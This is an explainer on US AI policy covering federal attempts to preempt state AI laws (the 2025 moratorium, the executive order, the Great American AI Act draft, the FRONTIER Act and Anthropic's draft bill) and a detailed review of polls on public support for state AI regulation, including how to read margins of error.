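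A rule that a person must make the final decision avoids most of these problems. It is easy to explain, costs less than a yearly assessment, and doesn't require legislators to agree on when unequal results are unfair. Existing regulators can often enforce it. Similarly, CAID finds that the AI bills that passed in Colorado tended to address a specific harm, build on existing law and provoke less opposition from industry.

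Duties to prevent bias remain in laws that cover a single industry. Colorado has restricted insurers' use of outside consumer data and predictive models since 2021, and the new act leaves that law in place. According to the Governor of California, a state law signed in September requires companies that build software for clinical decisions to make reasonable efforts to limit known or foreseeable bias. This duty is similar to the one Colorado dropped, but it applies only to tools used in patient care.

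## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Congress could override every state's AI laws at once. Since 2025, members have tried to do so through a budget bill, a defense bill and several standalone AI proposals. The White House has tried with an executive order, and companies have challenged state laws in court. By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the proposed overrides, and most state AI laws remained in force.

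### Two failures in 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law on AI for ten years. The moratorium covered AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems, and the bill included no federal rules to replace the state laws.

The Senate can pass a budget bill with a simple majority, but only if each part of it affects federal spending or revenue. Senators therefore turned the moratorium into a condition on federal broadband money. A proposed compromise would have shortened it to five years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The margin exaggerates the opposition because some of the moratorium's supporters, including its main sponsor, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose.

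President Trump revived the idea in November, writing that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", according to WLF (2026), a free-market legal foundation. Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. That month, 36 state attorneys general from both parties sent a letter on the issue, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). LawAI thought the attempt was unlikely to succeed, and the leaders left preemption out of the bill.

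### The executive order

Trump's executive order, signed on December 11, 2025, directed the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states over their AI laws. It told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override state standards, and told White House advisers to draft a bill for Congress.

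The advisers' proposed bill had to leave three subjects largely to the states: child safety, data centers and other computing infrastructure, and state governments' own purchase and use of AI. These exemptions apply only to the bill, so the order does not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law, though such a lawsuit would be awkward for an administration that says it wants to leave the subject to the states.

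A president can decide what federal lawyers argue in court and, within limits set by Congress, how agencies spend money. But a state can keep enforcing its law until a court blocks it. An act of Congress must also authorize conditions on grants, and the act that created the $42 billion broadband program doesn't mention AI. Colorado threatened to sue over the order, and state attorneys general opposed action by the FCC, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

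A president cannot erase state AI laws, but a federal agency's regulation can override them if Congress gave the agency power over the subject. The privacy group EPIC's argument that no president or agency can erase these laws, reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), is therefore too broad about agencies. The FCC's powers cover communications services such as telephone and broadcasting, and it is doubtful that they extend to AI models.

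So far the order has worked mainly as political pressure. The White House opposed Utah's frontier bill, which failed, and New York rewrote its law to match California's. But Illinois then added an audit requirement that no other state had, and California passed a series of AI laws in September. The threat to broadband money seems to have had little influence on which states passed AI laws, since those that passed none in early 2026 did not stand out in how much money they could lose.

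The White House published its proposals for a federal AI law in March 2026. According to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend, they would let states keep their general laws against fraud and child sexual abuse material but override most state rules on building and using AI. The firm found few federal restrictions in the proposals to replace those rules, and noted that the document has no legal force.

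### The Colorado case and the constitutional arguments

In April 2026, xAI sued to stop Colorado's 2024 act on automated decisions, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement, and legislators replaced the act in May. The case therefore left open the main constitutional questions, which will come up again with other laws.

Opponents of state AI laws rely on two main arguments. One is that the laws intrude on Congress's constitutional power over commerce between the states. Courts have inferred from this power that a state may not favor its own businesses over those from other states, or burden interstate commerce far more than its law benefits residents. But a law is not invalid just because it raises costs in other states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling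 pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, although nearly all of the affected farms were in other states. SB 53 looks fairly safe by this standard because it treats companies from every state alike, and many of those it covers are based in California.

The other argument, about free speech, is a greater threat to the states. Courts usually let states require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products, but they are more suspicious of laws that make companies give opinions on disputed subjects. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate content such as hate speech. A frontier developer could argue that SB 53 similarly forces it to publish opinions about catastrophic risks. California could reply that SB 53 lets companies choose their own methods and covers product safety, not companies' views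 on public debates. A federal court's refusal to block California's training data law gives this reply some support.

The free speech objection to laws like Colorado's 2024 act is instead that the state pushes developers to change their models' output.

### The draft of June 2026

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Unlike the moratorium, it offered federal rules in exchange for preemption.

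Most of the rules for frontier developers closely follow the state laws. FPF found that they use the same threshold of 10^26 operations, require the same kinds of safety framework and transparency report, and adopt California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. The main addition is a requirement that large frontier developers have a federally licensed outside organization check their compliance and judge whether they are doing enough about catastrophic risk, first within a year and then every six months. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. State attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules.

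In return, for three years no state could enforce a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". States could still enforce general laws and laws on what happens once a model is deployed. The draft's definition of development, quoted in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), covers what a developer does with a model "prior to its deployment", including training, fine-tuning, and testing whether the model is safe enough to release.

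### What would happen to SB 53

*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, says the draft would "federalize" the three frontier laws and lists them separately from the laws the draft would preempt. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft doesn't make this distinction. The table applies the draft's wording to the duties in SB 53.

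| Duty in SB 53 | Would California's duty survive? | What the draft offers instead |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No, because it governs how developers test models and decide on release | Nearly the same duty, with licensed outside review |
| Transparency report | Probably not, although companies publish it when they deploy a model | Nearly the same duty |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Probably not | Confidential reports to the federal government |
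| Incident reports | Unclear for incidents after deployment | Same deadlines; no actual harm needed, but deception by a model doesn't count |
| Whistleblower protection | Unclear, because it regulates employment | Protection for reporting violations of federal AI law, but not for warning about legal dangers |

Unlike California's SB 53, the federal draft would require a company to report the theft of its model weights even if nobody was hurt. But an employee who warned officials about a dangerous but legal project would have no federal protection, and could lose California's protection if a court decided that the draft displaced it.

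Preemption would end after three years unless Congress renewed it. The federal duties would continue, so companies could then face both sets of rules.

### What would happen to a chatbot law

The line between development and deployment is harder to apply to California's chatbot laws, SB 243 and SB 1119. A company can add a two-hour daily limit, or a reminder that the chatbot isn't a person, to a finished product, so those rules would almost certainly survive a federal override.

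SB 1119 also requires operators to take reasonable measures to keep their AI systems from expressing romantic interest in children, claiming to have emotions or flattering excessively. Operators might be able to comply by adding filters and standing instructions to a finished model. If they could comply only by retraining the model, a court could decide that the rule regulates development. Bullock thinks courts would look at a law's practical effect as well as its wording. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on certain meat sales because it "functions as a command to slaughterhouses", which federal law already regulated.

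The duty to assess risks to children before release looks most vulnerable to being overridden, because the draft's definition includes testing a model before deployment. But the definition covers only acts that a developer performs or directs. OpenAI both trains models and offers a chatbot, so it could argue that the draft exempts it from the assessment. A start-up that builds a companion app on OpenAI's model could not easily make that argument and might still have to do the assessment, which legislators probably did not intend.

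Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly reach well beyond frontier safety, to California's law on training data, Texas's HB 149 and Colorado's 2026 act. He is less sure about chatbot laws. *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says the definition matters so much because companies do all their core safety work during development. A state that can regulate only deployment may be able to punish the harm a model does but not require the developer to fix the model.

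### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

The sponsors narrowed the preemption clause within two months. On July 23, 2026, they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only frontier models. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers regarding catastrophic risk disclosures, outside audits, and incident reports. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) expressly protects state laws on harm to minors, so SB 1119 would be much safer from preemption than under the June draft.

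The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets of the clause. The word "new" is an odd choice for that purpose, since a state could argue that duties already in force are not new. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive because they fall outside the three areas.

The FRONTIER Act would also give the Commerce Department an emergency power found in none of the state laws. The secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days, and the secretary could issue it without warning if there were no time to give one. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day. No other federal power could be used to restrict a model on those grounds.

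That last rule would have mattered in June, when the administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its Fable 5 model. This was eight days after the sponsors released their first draft. According to Bullock, the order in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. He calls its legal basis potentially questionable and notes that Anthropic got no due process.

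In June, Anthropic asked Congress not to block state AI laws without passing a "rigorous" federal law, according to Rozen's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). On October 16, Politico published Anthropic's own confidential bill, which the company had been showing to congressional offices. The bill would let the government block a model only over an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

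| | June draft | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Laws specifically regulating model development, for three years | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date | Some state AI laws |
| Outside reviewers | Licensed; review every six months | Yearly compliance audit; licensed reviewers also assess the very largest developers | Registered with the Commerce Department, but not licensed |
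| Stopping a model | Attorneys general can ask a court to stop violations | Commerce secretary can issue an emergency order | Government must show a court that the risk is imminent |

In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and said it would arguably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. The Fable 5 episode supports his second point, since the administration acted then without going to court. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted in law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected that legislators would treat the draft as Anthropic's opening request. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough"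 and promised to rewrite it, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

### The case for one national law

Supporters of preemption usually argue first that differing state laws are costly, because a company that sells the same product nationwide would have to track fifty legislatures, and small companies can less easily afford the lawyers. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* summarizes the proponents' view that consistent national standards would support innovation. Another argument is that state laws can be undemocratic, because if developers write one safety framework for the whole country, California's legislature in effect sets policy for people in Ohio, who can't vote for it.

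The national security argument is stronger. Bullock opposes the June draft as written but argues that only the federal government can handle the most serious risks, because it has the experts, access to secret intelligence and experience writing technical rules. The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, up from $15 million.

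Federal rules could also fix a weakness in SB 53. Bullock points to xAI, which complies with the act by publishing a short, general framework, and California can't demand a better one. The FRONTIER Act would make the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks, which could improve the ones companies publish.

### The case for leaving states free

Opponents reply that Congress keeps proposing to remove state laws before it has a replacement in place. The moratorium included no replacement. The FRONTIER Act includes one, but ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that preemption would take effect at once, while the market for federal reviewers would take years to develop. The bill gives large developers a year to publish a federal framework and hire an auditor. During that year, California could lose its power to enforce SB 53's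 framework requirement before any federal requirement is in force. Congress could close this gap by delaying preemption until the federal requirements begin.

The lack of an end date is harder to fix, because the two sides disagree about its purpose. According to Roll Call, ARI president Brad Carson said in a statement that the June draft turned the floor set by state laws into a "federal ceiling". Bullock says state legislators designed their frontier laws as first steps, and he expects them to pass stricter ones as the dangers become clearer. He adds that a federal law that seems adequate in 2026 could block those improvements, and Congress might take many years to update it.

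The state investigations and lawsuit that followed OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face show the value of having many enforcers. If one federal agency were the only regulator, a single official who doubted the risks could leave the law unenforced. Both federal bills partly address this by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal rules. The example doesn't prove that states need their own frontier laws, because the attorneys general relied on general laws, which both bills would leave in place.

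### Does the patchwork cost much?

Complying with several state laws currently seems to add little burden for frontier developers, because the laws of California, New York and Illinois are nearly identical. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline, and it can send much the same text to each state. The remaining burden is mostly registration, fees, small differences in wording and the Illinois audit.

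Complying with the federal bills might cost these companies more than complying with the state laws, though the extra expense may be worthwhile. Illinois requires one audit a year, while the June draft would have required a review every six months that also judged whether the company's safeguards were adequate.

The FRONTIER Act would remove state rules where they are nearly identical. It would leave in place most state laws on chatbots and automated decisions, which differ much more from state to state and apply to far more companies, including small ones.

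The cost argument therefore depends on what states might do next. The Massachusetts Senate has voted to require independent testing every 120 days, and a few more laws like that could leave developers facing different requirements in different states. Companies have good reason to worry about this, but the laws that would raise their costs are the same stricter laws that opponents of preemption want. The dispute is less about paperwork than about whether states should be able to demand more from developers than Congress does.

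### After the midterm elections

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of September. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, it will expire and have to be reintroduced.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks the new Congress could pass a federal standard and supervise the industry more closely. A moratorium on state AI laws with nothing in return now looks very unlikely. Bullock reports that before the elections, a Democratic commission in the House said the June draft did "not meet the enormity of the moment". Democrats will therefore probably want stronger federal duties or narrower preemption.

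But they can't pass a law alone, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto legislation until January 2029. WLF's view that preemption requires a bipartisan compromise is at least as true after the elections as before. New York's frontier law and most of Illinois's take effect in January 2027, before the new Congress is likely to vote on any replacement.

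## What polls find about support for state AI laws

Whether Congress overrides state AI laws will depend partly on what its members think voters want, and both supporters and opponents of an override cite polls. Pollsters have asked whether government should regulate AI at all, whether states should do it, and whether particular laws are a good idea. Support for one doesn't imply support for the others. Someone might want strict rules on AI, prefer that Congress write them, and still oppose a law that stops states from acting in the meantime.

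### How to read a poll

A pollster questions a sample of people to estimate what a larger group thinks, such as all adults, registered voters or likely voters (those the pollster expects to vote). The most reliable samples are random. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a University of Pennsylvania survey, used a randomly selected panel. Many cheaper polls rely on people who signed up to take online surveys, and they may differ from everyone else in ways the pollster can't see.

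Pollsters weight their results, counting some answers more than others, because no sample matches the population exactly. MassINC Polling Group's *Anthropic AI Survey* (2026) included 1,264 registered voters in Massachusetts, at least 150 of them Asian American or Pacific Islander. That group makes up 5 percent of the weighted results, equivalent to about 63 people, so its members counted for less than half as much as the average respondent.

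The margin of error measures how far a result is likely to be off by chance. For a random sample it is roughly:

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of people who gave a particular answer and n is the number of people asked. Pollsters usually report the margin for p = 0.5, where it is largest. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) describes a poll of 1,022 voters. Its margin is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 1,022) = 0.031, or about 3 percentage points either way. In about 95 of 100 such polls, the result would fall within that distance of the true figure.

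Results for a subgroup are less certain, and a lead is less certain than a single percentage, because people who leave one side often join the other. In the Common Sense Media poll, Republicans opposed a ban on state AI laws by 50 percent to 31, a lead of 19 points. If 400 of the 1,022 voters were Republicans, the margin for that lead would be:

1.96 × √((0.50 + 0.31 − 0.19²) ÷ 400) = 0.086

That is about 9 points, so the true lead was probably between 10 and 28.

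Weighting makes the margin of error larger still. Annenberg reports a design effect of 1.67, which means its 1,320 respondents give about as much precision as a random sample of 790. The same design effect would raise the margin of error on the Republican lead from about 9 points to 11. Republicans would still clearly be against the ban, but the lead could be 10 points or 25.

A poll's margin of error accounts only for random sampling error, not for bias from a badly chosen sample or a leading question. A sponsor with an interest in the answer can also choose which questions to ask and which results to publish.

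### Support for regulating AI at all

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. In June and July 2026, 68 percent of adults told Annenberg that the government had done too little to regulate it, 22 percent said it had done about the right amount, and 8 percent said it had done too much. The share who said too little was 65 percent in the spring, but the change is small enough that it could be due to chance.

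In an early June poll of registered voters by The Center Square, a news site, 45 percent said there was too little regulation, a much lower share than in Annenberg's poll. Another 23 percent said there was about the right amount, and 13 percent said there was too much. About a fifth of respondents gave none of these answers, compared with 1 percent in Annenberg's poll, which explains part of the gap. In both polls, people who wanted more regulation outnumbered those who wanted less by at least three to one.

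Other polls also found support for regulating AI. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. *AJC poll* (Donastorg, 2026) reported in October that nearly seven in ten likely voters in Georgia wanted the US government to do more to regulate AI rather than leave it to companies. The same month, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Scripps News, 2026), though someone can think that without supporting any particular law.

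In the summer of 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults for *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It gave them background on several proposals, along with arguments for and against each. One proposal would require AI programs to pass tests before anyone could use them for important decisions about people, such as hiring or lending. Respondents read five arguments on each side. Majorities found every opposing argument at least somewhat convincing, including that testing would slow innovation and give federal officials too much power, but 79 percent still favored the proposal.

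That proposal is stricter than Colorado's 2024 act because it would let the government or an approved outsider keep a system off the market. Its popularity suggests that Colorado's broad duty did not fail because of public opposition. The sample is weak because it came from opt-in panels and the response rate was 7.9 percent. Respondents were also asked about a federal rule, so the results don't show that people want states to write one.

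### Whether Congress should block state laws

The Common Sense Media poll, conducted by Echelon Insights, came out in late May 2025, a week after the House passed the ten-year moratorium. Fifty-nine percent of voters opposed putting the moratorium in the budget bill, and 73 percent wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI.

The poll also found that 81 percent agreed with a statement that AI is exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade." That figure is less useful than the 59 percent because the statement is one-sided. Among Republicans, 78 percent agreed with the statement, but only 50 percent opposed the moratorium when asked about it directly.

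The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative-leaning research group that opposes preemption, polled voters through YouGov in June 2025. It found that 55 percent opposed legislation to "block states from regulating AI for ten years" and 18 percent supported it (Toscano and Bailey, 2025, *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*).

The Institute for Family Studies asked again in November, when Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the annual defense bill. In its *Poll*, 57 percent opposed preemption, 19 percent favored it and 24 percent were unsure, nearly the same as five months earlier. Among Trump voters, only 43 percent were opposed, with 25 percent in favor and 32 percent unsure. Among Harris voters, 70 percent were opposed and 14 percent in favor. These figures don't support the statement in the institute's summary that majorities "across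 parties" rejected the idea.

A few days later, a poll from the advocacy group Demand Progress found a closer split, with 52 percent of likely voters saying states should be allowed to make their own AI laws and 35 percent saying they should not (*National AI Toplines*, 2025). In a larger survey in December, 62 percent of voters said state governments should be free to regulate AI in businesses and homes, according to *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026).

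An industry poll seems to contradict these findings. In June 2025, TechNet, a trade group that wants a national standard, had Morning Consult ask 2,065 registered voters to choose between two policies. TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025) reports that 71 percent preferred "a single national development policy" and 29 percent preferred "50 individual states mandating their own development policies". Respondents could not say they were unsure or wanted both. After further questions, several about the drawbacks of having many state laws, the share preferring a national policy rose to 76 percent.

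TechNet asked respondents to choose between one national policy and fifty state policies, while the other pollsters asked whether to stop states from acting. People who want a national law could oppose a ban on state laws without contradicting themselves, especially a ban that came with no national law, like the 2025 moratorium. To test this, Demand Progress asked respondents to choose between a federal minimum that states could add to and a single national standard that states could not exceed. Fifty-three percent preferred the minimum, and 34 percent preferred the single standard.

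Each of these sponsors got a result that suited it. But a children's advocacy group, a conservative institute and a progressive campaign group, using different pollsters and questions, all found more people against blocking state laws than for it. It is therefore fairly certain that opponents outnumber supporters, but the size of their lead is unclear, since it was 17 points in one poll and 38 in another taken the same month.

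Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against big technology companies, went further in a May 2026 poll in the California district of Representative Jay Obernolte. It told 866 likely voters that a bill by Obernolte would "weaken or water down existing California laws" against AI's most dangerous harms, including biological weapons (Tech Oversight, 2026). The poll was conducted three weeks before Obernolte and Trahan released their draft, which also contained new federal duties. A question like this can show how voters respond to an attack on the bill, but it is poor evidence of what they think about preemption.

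### States or Washington

Support for the states is lower when people have to choose which level of government should lead. In an Annenberg poll from February and March 2026, 52 percent said the federal government should take the lead on regulating AI, 15 percent said state governments should, and 33 percent were unsure. This is probably the best single measure of the preference, because Annenberg used a random sample and has no known stake in preemption. But the poll didn't offer "both", which was the most popular answer in the Common Sense Media poll.

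In December 2025, Fox News gave voters more options, and none had a clear lead. Twenty-eight percent wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26 percent the states, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. Together, Congress and the president drew 35 percent. In May 2026, Fox let voters assign responsibility to more than one group. Fifty-four percent thought the industry should have a great deal of responsibility, 51 percent thought the federal government should, and 39 percent thought state governments should (Balara, 2026).

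Many people who want the federal government to lead on AI regulation doubt that it can do so well. In a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, 67 percent had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, according to The Next Web. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* found more doubt among Democrats than among Republicans. But Democrats were also more likely to want federal leadership in Annenberg's survey, which began the same day as Pew's. They may have been thinking of a government they would prefer to the current one.

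Some evidence suggests that people trust the states more. In the Echelon Insights poll, 53 percent trusted state and local leaders over members of Congress to regulate AI appropriately, according to Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026). Public Citizen is an advocacy group, and its collection of polls is selective. It leaves out TechNet's poll. It also reports the December Fox News poll's finding that few voters want the president to regulate AI, but omits that the most common choice was the industry.

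In Massachusetts, MassINC asked voters whether the state should take a leading role in setting safety rules for powerful AI systems or wait for the federal government. Sixty-six percent wanted the state to lead and 21 percent wanted it to wait. Of those who preferred to wait, 43 percent thought Massachusetts should pass its own rules if the federal government did nothing. They make up 9 percent of all voters, so about 75 percent in total would want state rules in that case.

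MassINC's figure is far above the 15 percent who chose the states in Annenberg's survey. Party can't explain much of the gap, even though Massachusetts is a Democratic state, because Democrats nationally were no more supportive of state leadership than Republicans. The options each poll offered probably matter more. Annenberg's respondents chose between two governments that might both act, while MassINC's chose between acting now and waiting.

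| Date | Sample | Source and sponsor | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,022 voters | Common Sense Media, with Echelon Insights | Budget provision to stop states from regulating AI for ten years | 59% opposed |
| June 2025 | 2,065 registered voters | TechNet | "A single national development policy" or "50 individual states mandating their own" | 71% national, 29% states |
| June 2025 | 763 people who voted in 2024 | Toscano and Bailey, for the Institute for Family Studies | Legislation to "block states from regulating AI for ten years" | 55% opposed, 18% in favor |
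| November 2025 | About 1,000 voters | Institute for Family Studies | Adding to a military spending bill a provision to "block states from regulating artificial intelligence" | 57% opposed, 19% in favor, 24% unsure |
| November 2025 | 2,257 likely voters | Demand Progress | Whether states should "be allowed to make their own laws" on AI | 52% yes, 35% no, 12% unsure |
| December 2025 | Almost 6,200 voters, with extra interviews in six states | Toscano and Stone, for the Institute for Family Studies | Whether states should be free to regulate AI in businesses and at home | 62% yes |
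| February–March 2026 | 1,330 adults | Annenberg | Which level of government should "take the lead on regulating" AI | 52% federal, 15% states, 33% unsure |
| June–July 2026 | 1,264 Massachusetts registered voters | MassINC Polling Group, for Anthropic | Whether Massachusetts should "take a leading role" or wait for the federal government | 66% lead, 21% wait, 13% unsure |
| June–July 2026 | The same voters | MassINC Polling Group, for Anthropic | A Massachusetts law on catastrophic risks, safety plans, incident reports and penalties | 75% in favor, 13% opposed, 12% unsure |

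### Particular laws and duties

The MassINC poll is the most detailed on a frontier law. Pollsters asked about a proposal to make the largest AI companies assess catastrophic risks, publish safety plans, report serious incidents to the attorney general and pay penalties if they failed to comply. They explained catastrophic risks with examples such as nuclear harms and large cyberattacks. Fifty-one percent of respondents strongly supported the proposal and 24 percent somewhat supported it. When told that New York and California had adopted similar rules, 79 percent supported doing the same.

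The pollsters then went through nine duties one at a time, most of them close to SB 53's. All nine had large majorities:

| Duty | Support |
|---|---|
| Report an urgent problem within 24 hours if lives are at risk | 91% |
| Protect employees who report serious safety problems | 88% |
| Update the safety plan at least once a year | 87% |
| Explain publicly how the company handles major risks | 86% |
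| Tell the attorney general about serious problems within 15 days | 86% |
| Explain publicly any major change to the safety plan | 85% |
| Check regularly whether systems could cause very serious harm | 85% |
| Check whether safety steps are working | 85% |
| Pay up to $1 million for each violation | 77% |

Fines were the least popular item, but the poll doesn't show why. Some people may have thought $1 million was too much, and others may have thought it was trivial for a company of that size. On enforcement, 39 percent wanted a separate state agency or commission, 33 percent preferred the attorney general, and 13 percent would leave it mostly to the companies. New York's new office is closer to a separate agency, while California's arrangement is closer to enforcement by the attorney general.

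Anthropic paid for the poll and has endorsed laws of this kind, so some caution is sensible. Respondents did not simply approve everything, though, as only 50 percent backed another part of the proposal, a state fund to support AI companies and research, and 31 percent opposed it. A bigger reservation is that most respondents were reacting to the pollsters' description, since only 13 percent had heard a great deal or a fair amount about Massachusetts legislators' efforts to write safety rules.

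That description also doesn't match what the Massachusetts Senate passed in July. MassINC finished its interviews three weeks before the vote and didn't ask about outside testing or audits. The 75 percent is therefore better evidence of support for a law like California's than for the stricter Senate text. The closest evidence on audits is from the national Maryland survey, in which 78 percent wanted the government to be able to audit AI programs that make important decisions about people. Such an audit is different from checking whether a frontier developer follows its safety framework.

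Utah offers the best comparison from a Republican-led state. The Institute for Family Studies surveyed more than 500 voters there in December 2025, and 63 percent of Republicans and 68 percent of Democrats supported the right of states to regulate AI. The institute's *Utah Poll* (2026) infers from this, and from support for fining companies whose AI causes harm, that the state's frontier AI bill, HB 286, would be popular, though its own survey didn't ask about the bill. It also cites a Public Opinion Strategies poll that did ask and found 90 percent in favor, but the bill failed. Without the wording, it is hard to know how much weight to give that figure, but only a very slanted question would produce 90 percent support for an unpopular bill.

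*AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported similarly broad support in two other Republican-leaning states shortly before the midterm elections.

Several requirements in the narrower state laws are popular too, although pollsters have often asked about them as national rules. In the Maryland survey, 80 percent wanted labels on deepfakes and 74 percent wanted companies to tell the government, on request, how they had trained their AI. California's training data law goes further in one way by requiring companies to publish a summary. In the Institute for Family Studies' December survey, 76 percent of voters wanted employers to report layoffs caused by AI, which Connecticut and California now require in some form.

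Rules for chatbots get the most support. In a February 2026 survey of parents cited by Public Citizen, 85 percent thought the law should require an alert to parents if a child discusses something harmful or illegal with a chatbot. California's SB 1119 doesn't require that alert, since an operator can offer the child a crisis line instead. Non-parents might be less supportive, and the survey didn't ask teenagers.

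### How far apart the parties are

Democrats usually support regulating AI more than Republicans do, but majorities of both parties support it. The gap is wider on whether states should be free to regulate AI themselves, and often neither position has a majority among Republicans.

| Question | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg, June–July 2026) | 80% | 61% | 58% |
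| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly (Gallup, 2025) | 88% | 79% | 79% |
| US government should do more to regulate AI (Donastorg, Georgia, October 2026) | 82% | Not given | 61% |
| Test AI before it makes important decisions (Program for Public Consultation, 2025) | 81% | 63% | 84% |
| States should be allowed their own AI laws (Demand Progress, November 2025) | 57% | 54% | 47% |
| States should be able to add to a federal minimum (Demand Progress, November 2025) | 61% | 60% | 38% |
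| Federal government should take the lead (Annenberg, February–March 2026) | 57% | 45% | 47% |

The Maryland result is unusual because Republicans favored testing slightly more than Democrats did, though the difference could be due to chance. A possible reason is that respondents there learned what the proposal would do and read arguments for and against it, while a general question about "regulation" may remind Republicans that they dislike regulation in general. In the Demand Progress poll, 61 percent of Republicans worried more that the government would regulate business too much than too little, but 62 percent worried more that it would regulate AI too little.

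Figures for independents are less reliable. Annenberg's summer survey included only 157 independents, so their 61 percent figure has a margin of error of about 10 points after weighting. In the Maryland survey, independents supported every proposal about AI companies less than members of either party did, but they had also read and heard less about AI.

In Annenberg's survey, 15 percent of Republicans wanted states to take the lead, the same share as among Democrats, despite Republicans' traditional preference for state power. Republicans were less likely than Democrats to choose the federal government, mainly because more of them were unsure.

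The finding most relevant to Congress may be that Republicans are more evenly divided on preemption when it comes with a national standard. They opposed the moratorium alone by 19 points in the Common Sense Media poll, and Trump voters opposed preemption in the defense bill by 18 points in the Institute for Family Studies poll. But when Demand Progress asked Republicans to choose between a federal minimum that states could add to and a single national standard, they preferred the single standard by 46 percent to 38. If about 550 Republicans answered, the margin of error on that lead is nearly 8 points even before weighting, so the two options may have been tied. When the next question described a federal standard with transparency requirements for major AI companies, 44 percent of Republicans favored letting states add rules and 40 percent favored preventing it.

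Republican voters therefore seem to oppose blocking state laws with nothing in return, and to be about evenly divided on a trade like the one in the FRONTIER Act. In both versions, Democrats and independents favored letting states add rules by roughly two to one or more. These results give Democratic leaders in Congress more reason than Republican leaders to insist on a federal minimum that states can exceed.

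## How firm public support is

Most Americans tell pollsters that they want AI regulated, and more oppose blocking state AI laws than support it. These opinions matter more to a legislator if people would keep them after hearing the other side, learning the cost or following a few more months of news. Few pollsters set out to test this, but they have asked about the same policies in many different ways, and the results give some evidence.

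### The same policy in different words

In late November 2025, two groups polled voters on state AI laws in the same week. In TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), 29 percent of registered voters chose state policies over a single national one. In the Demand Progress poll, 52 percent of likely voters wanted states to be allowed their own AI laws. This 23-point gap is much larger than either poll's margin of error, which was about 2 points.

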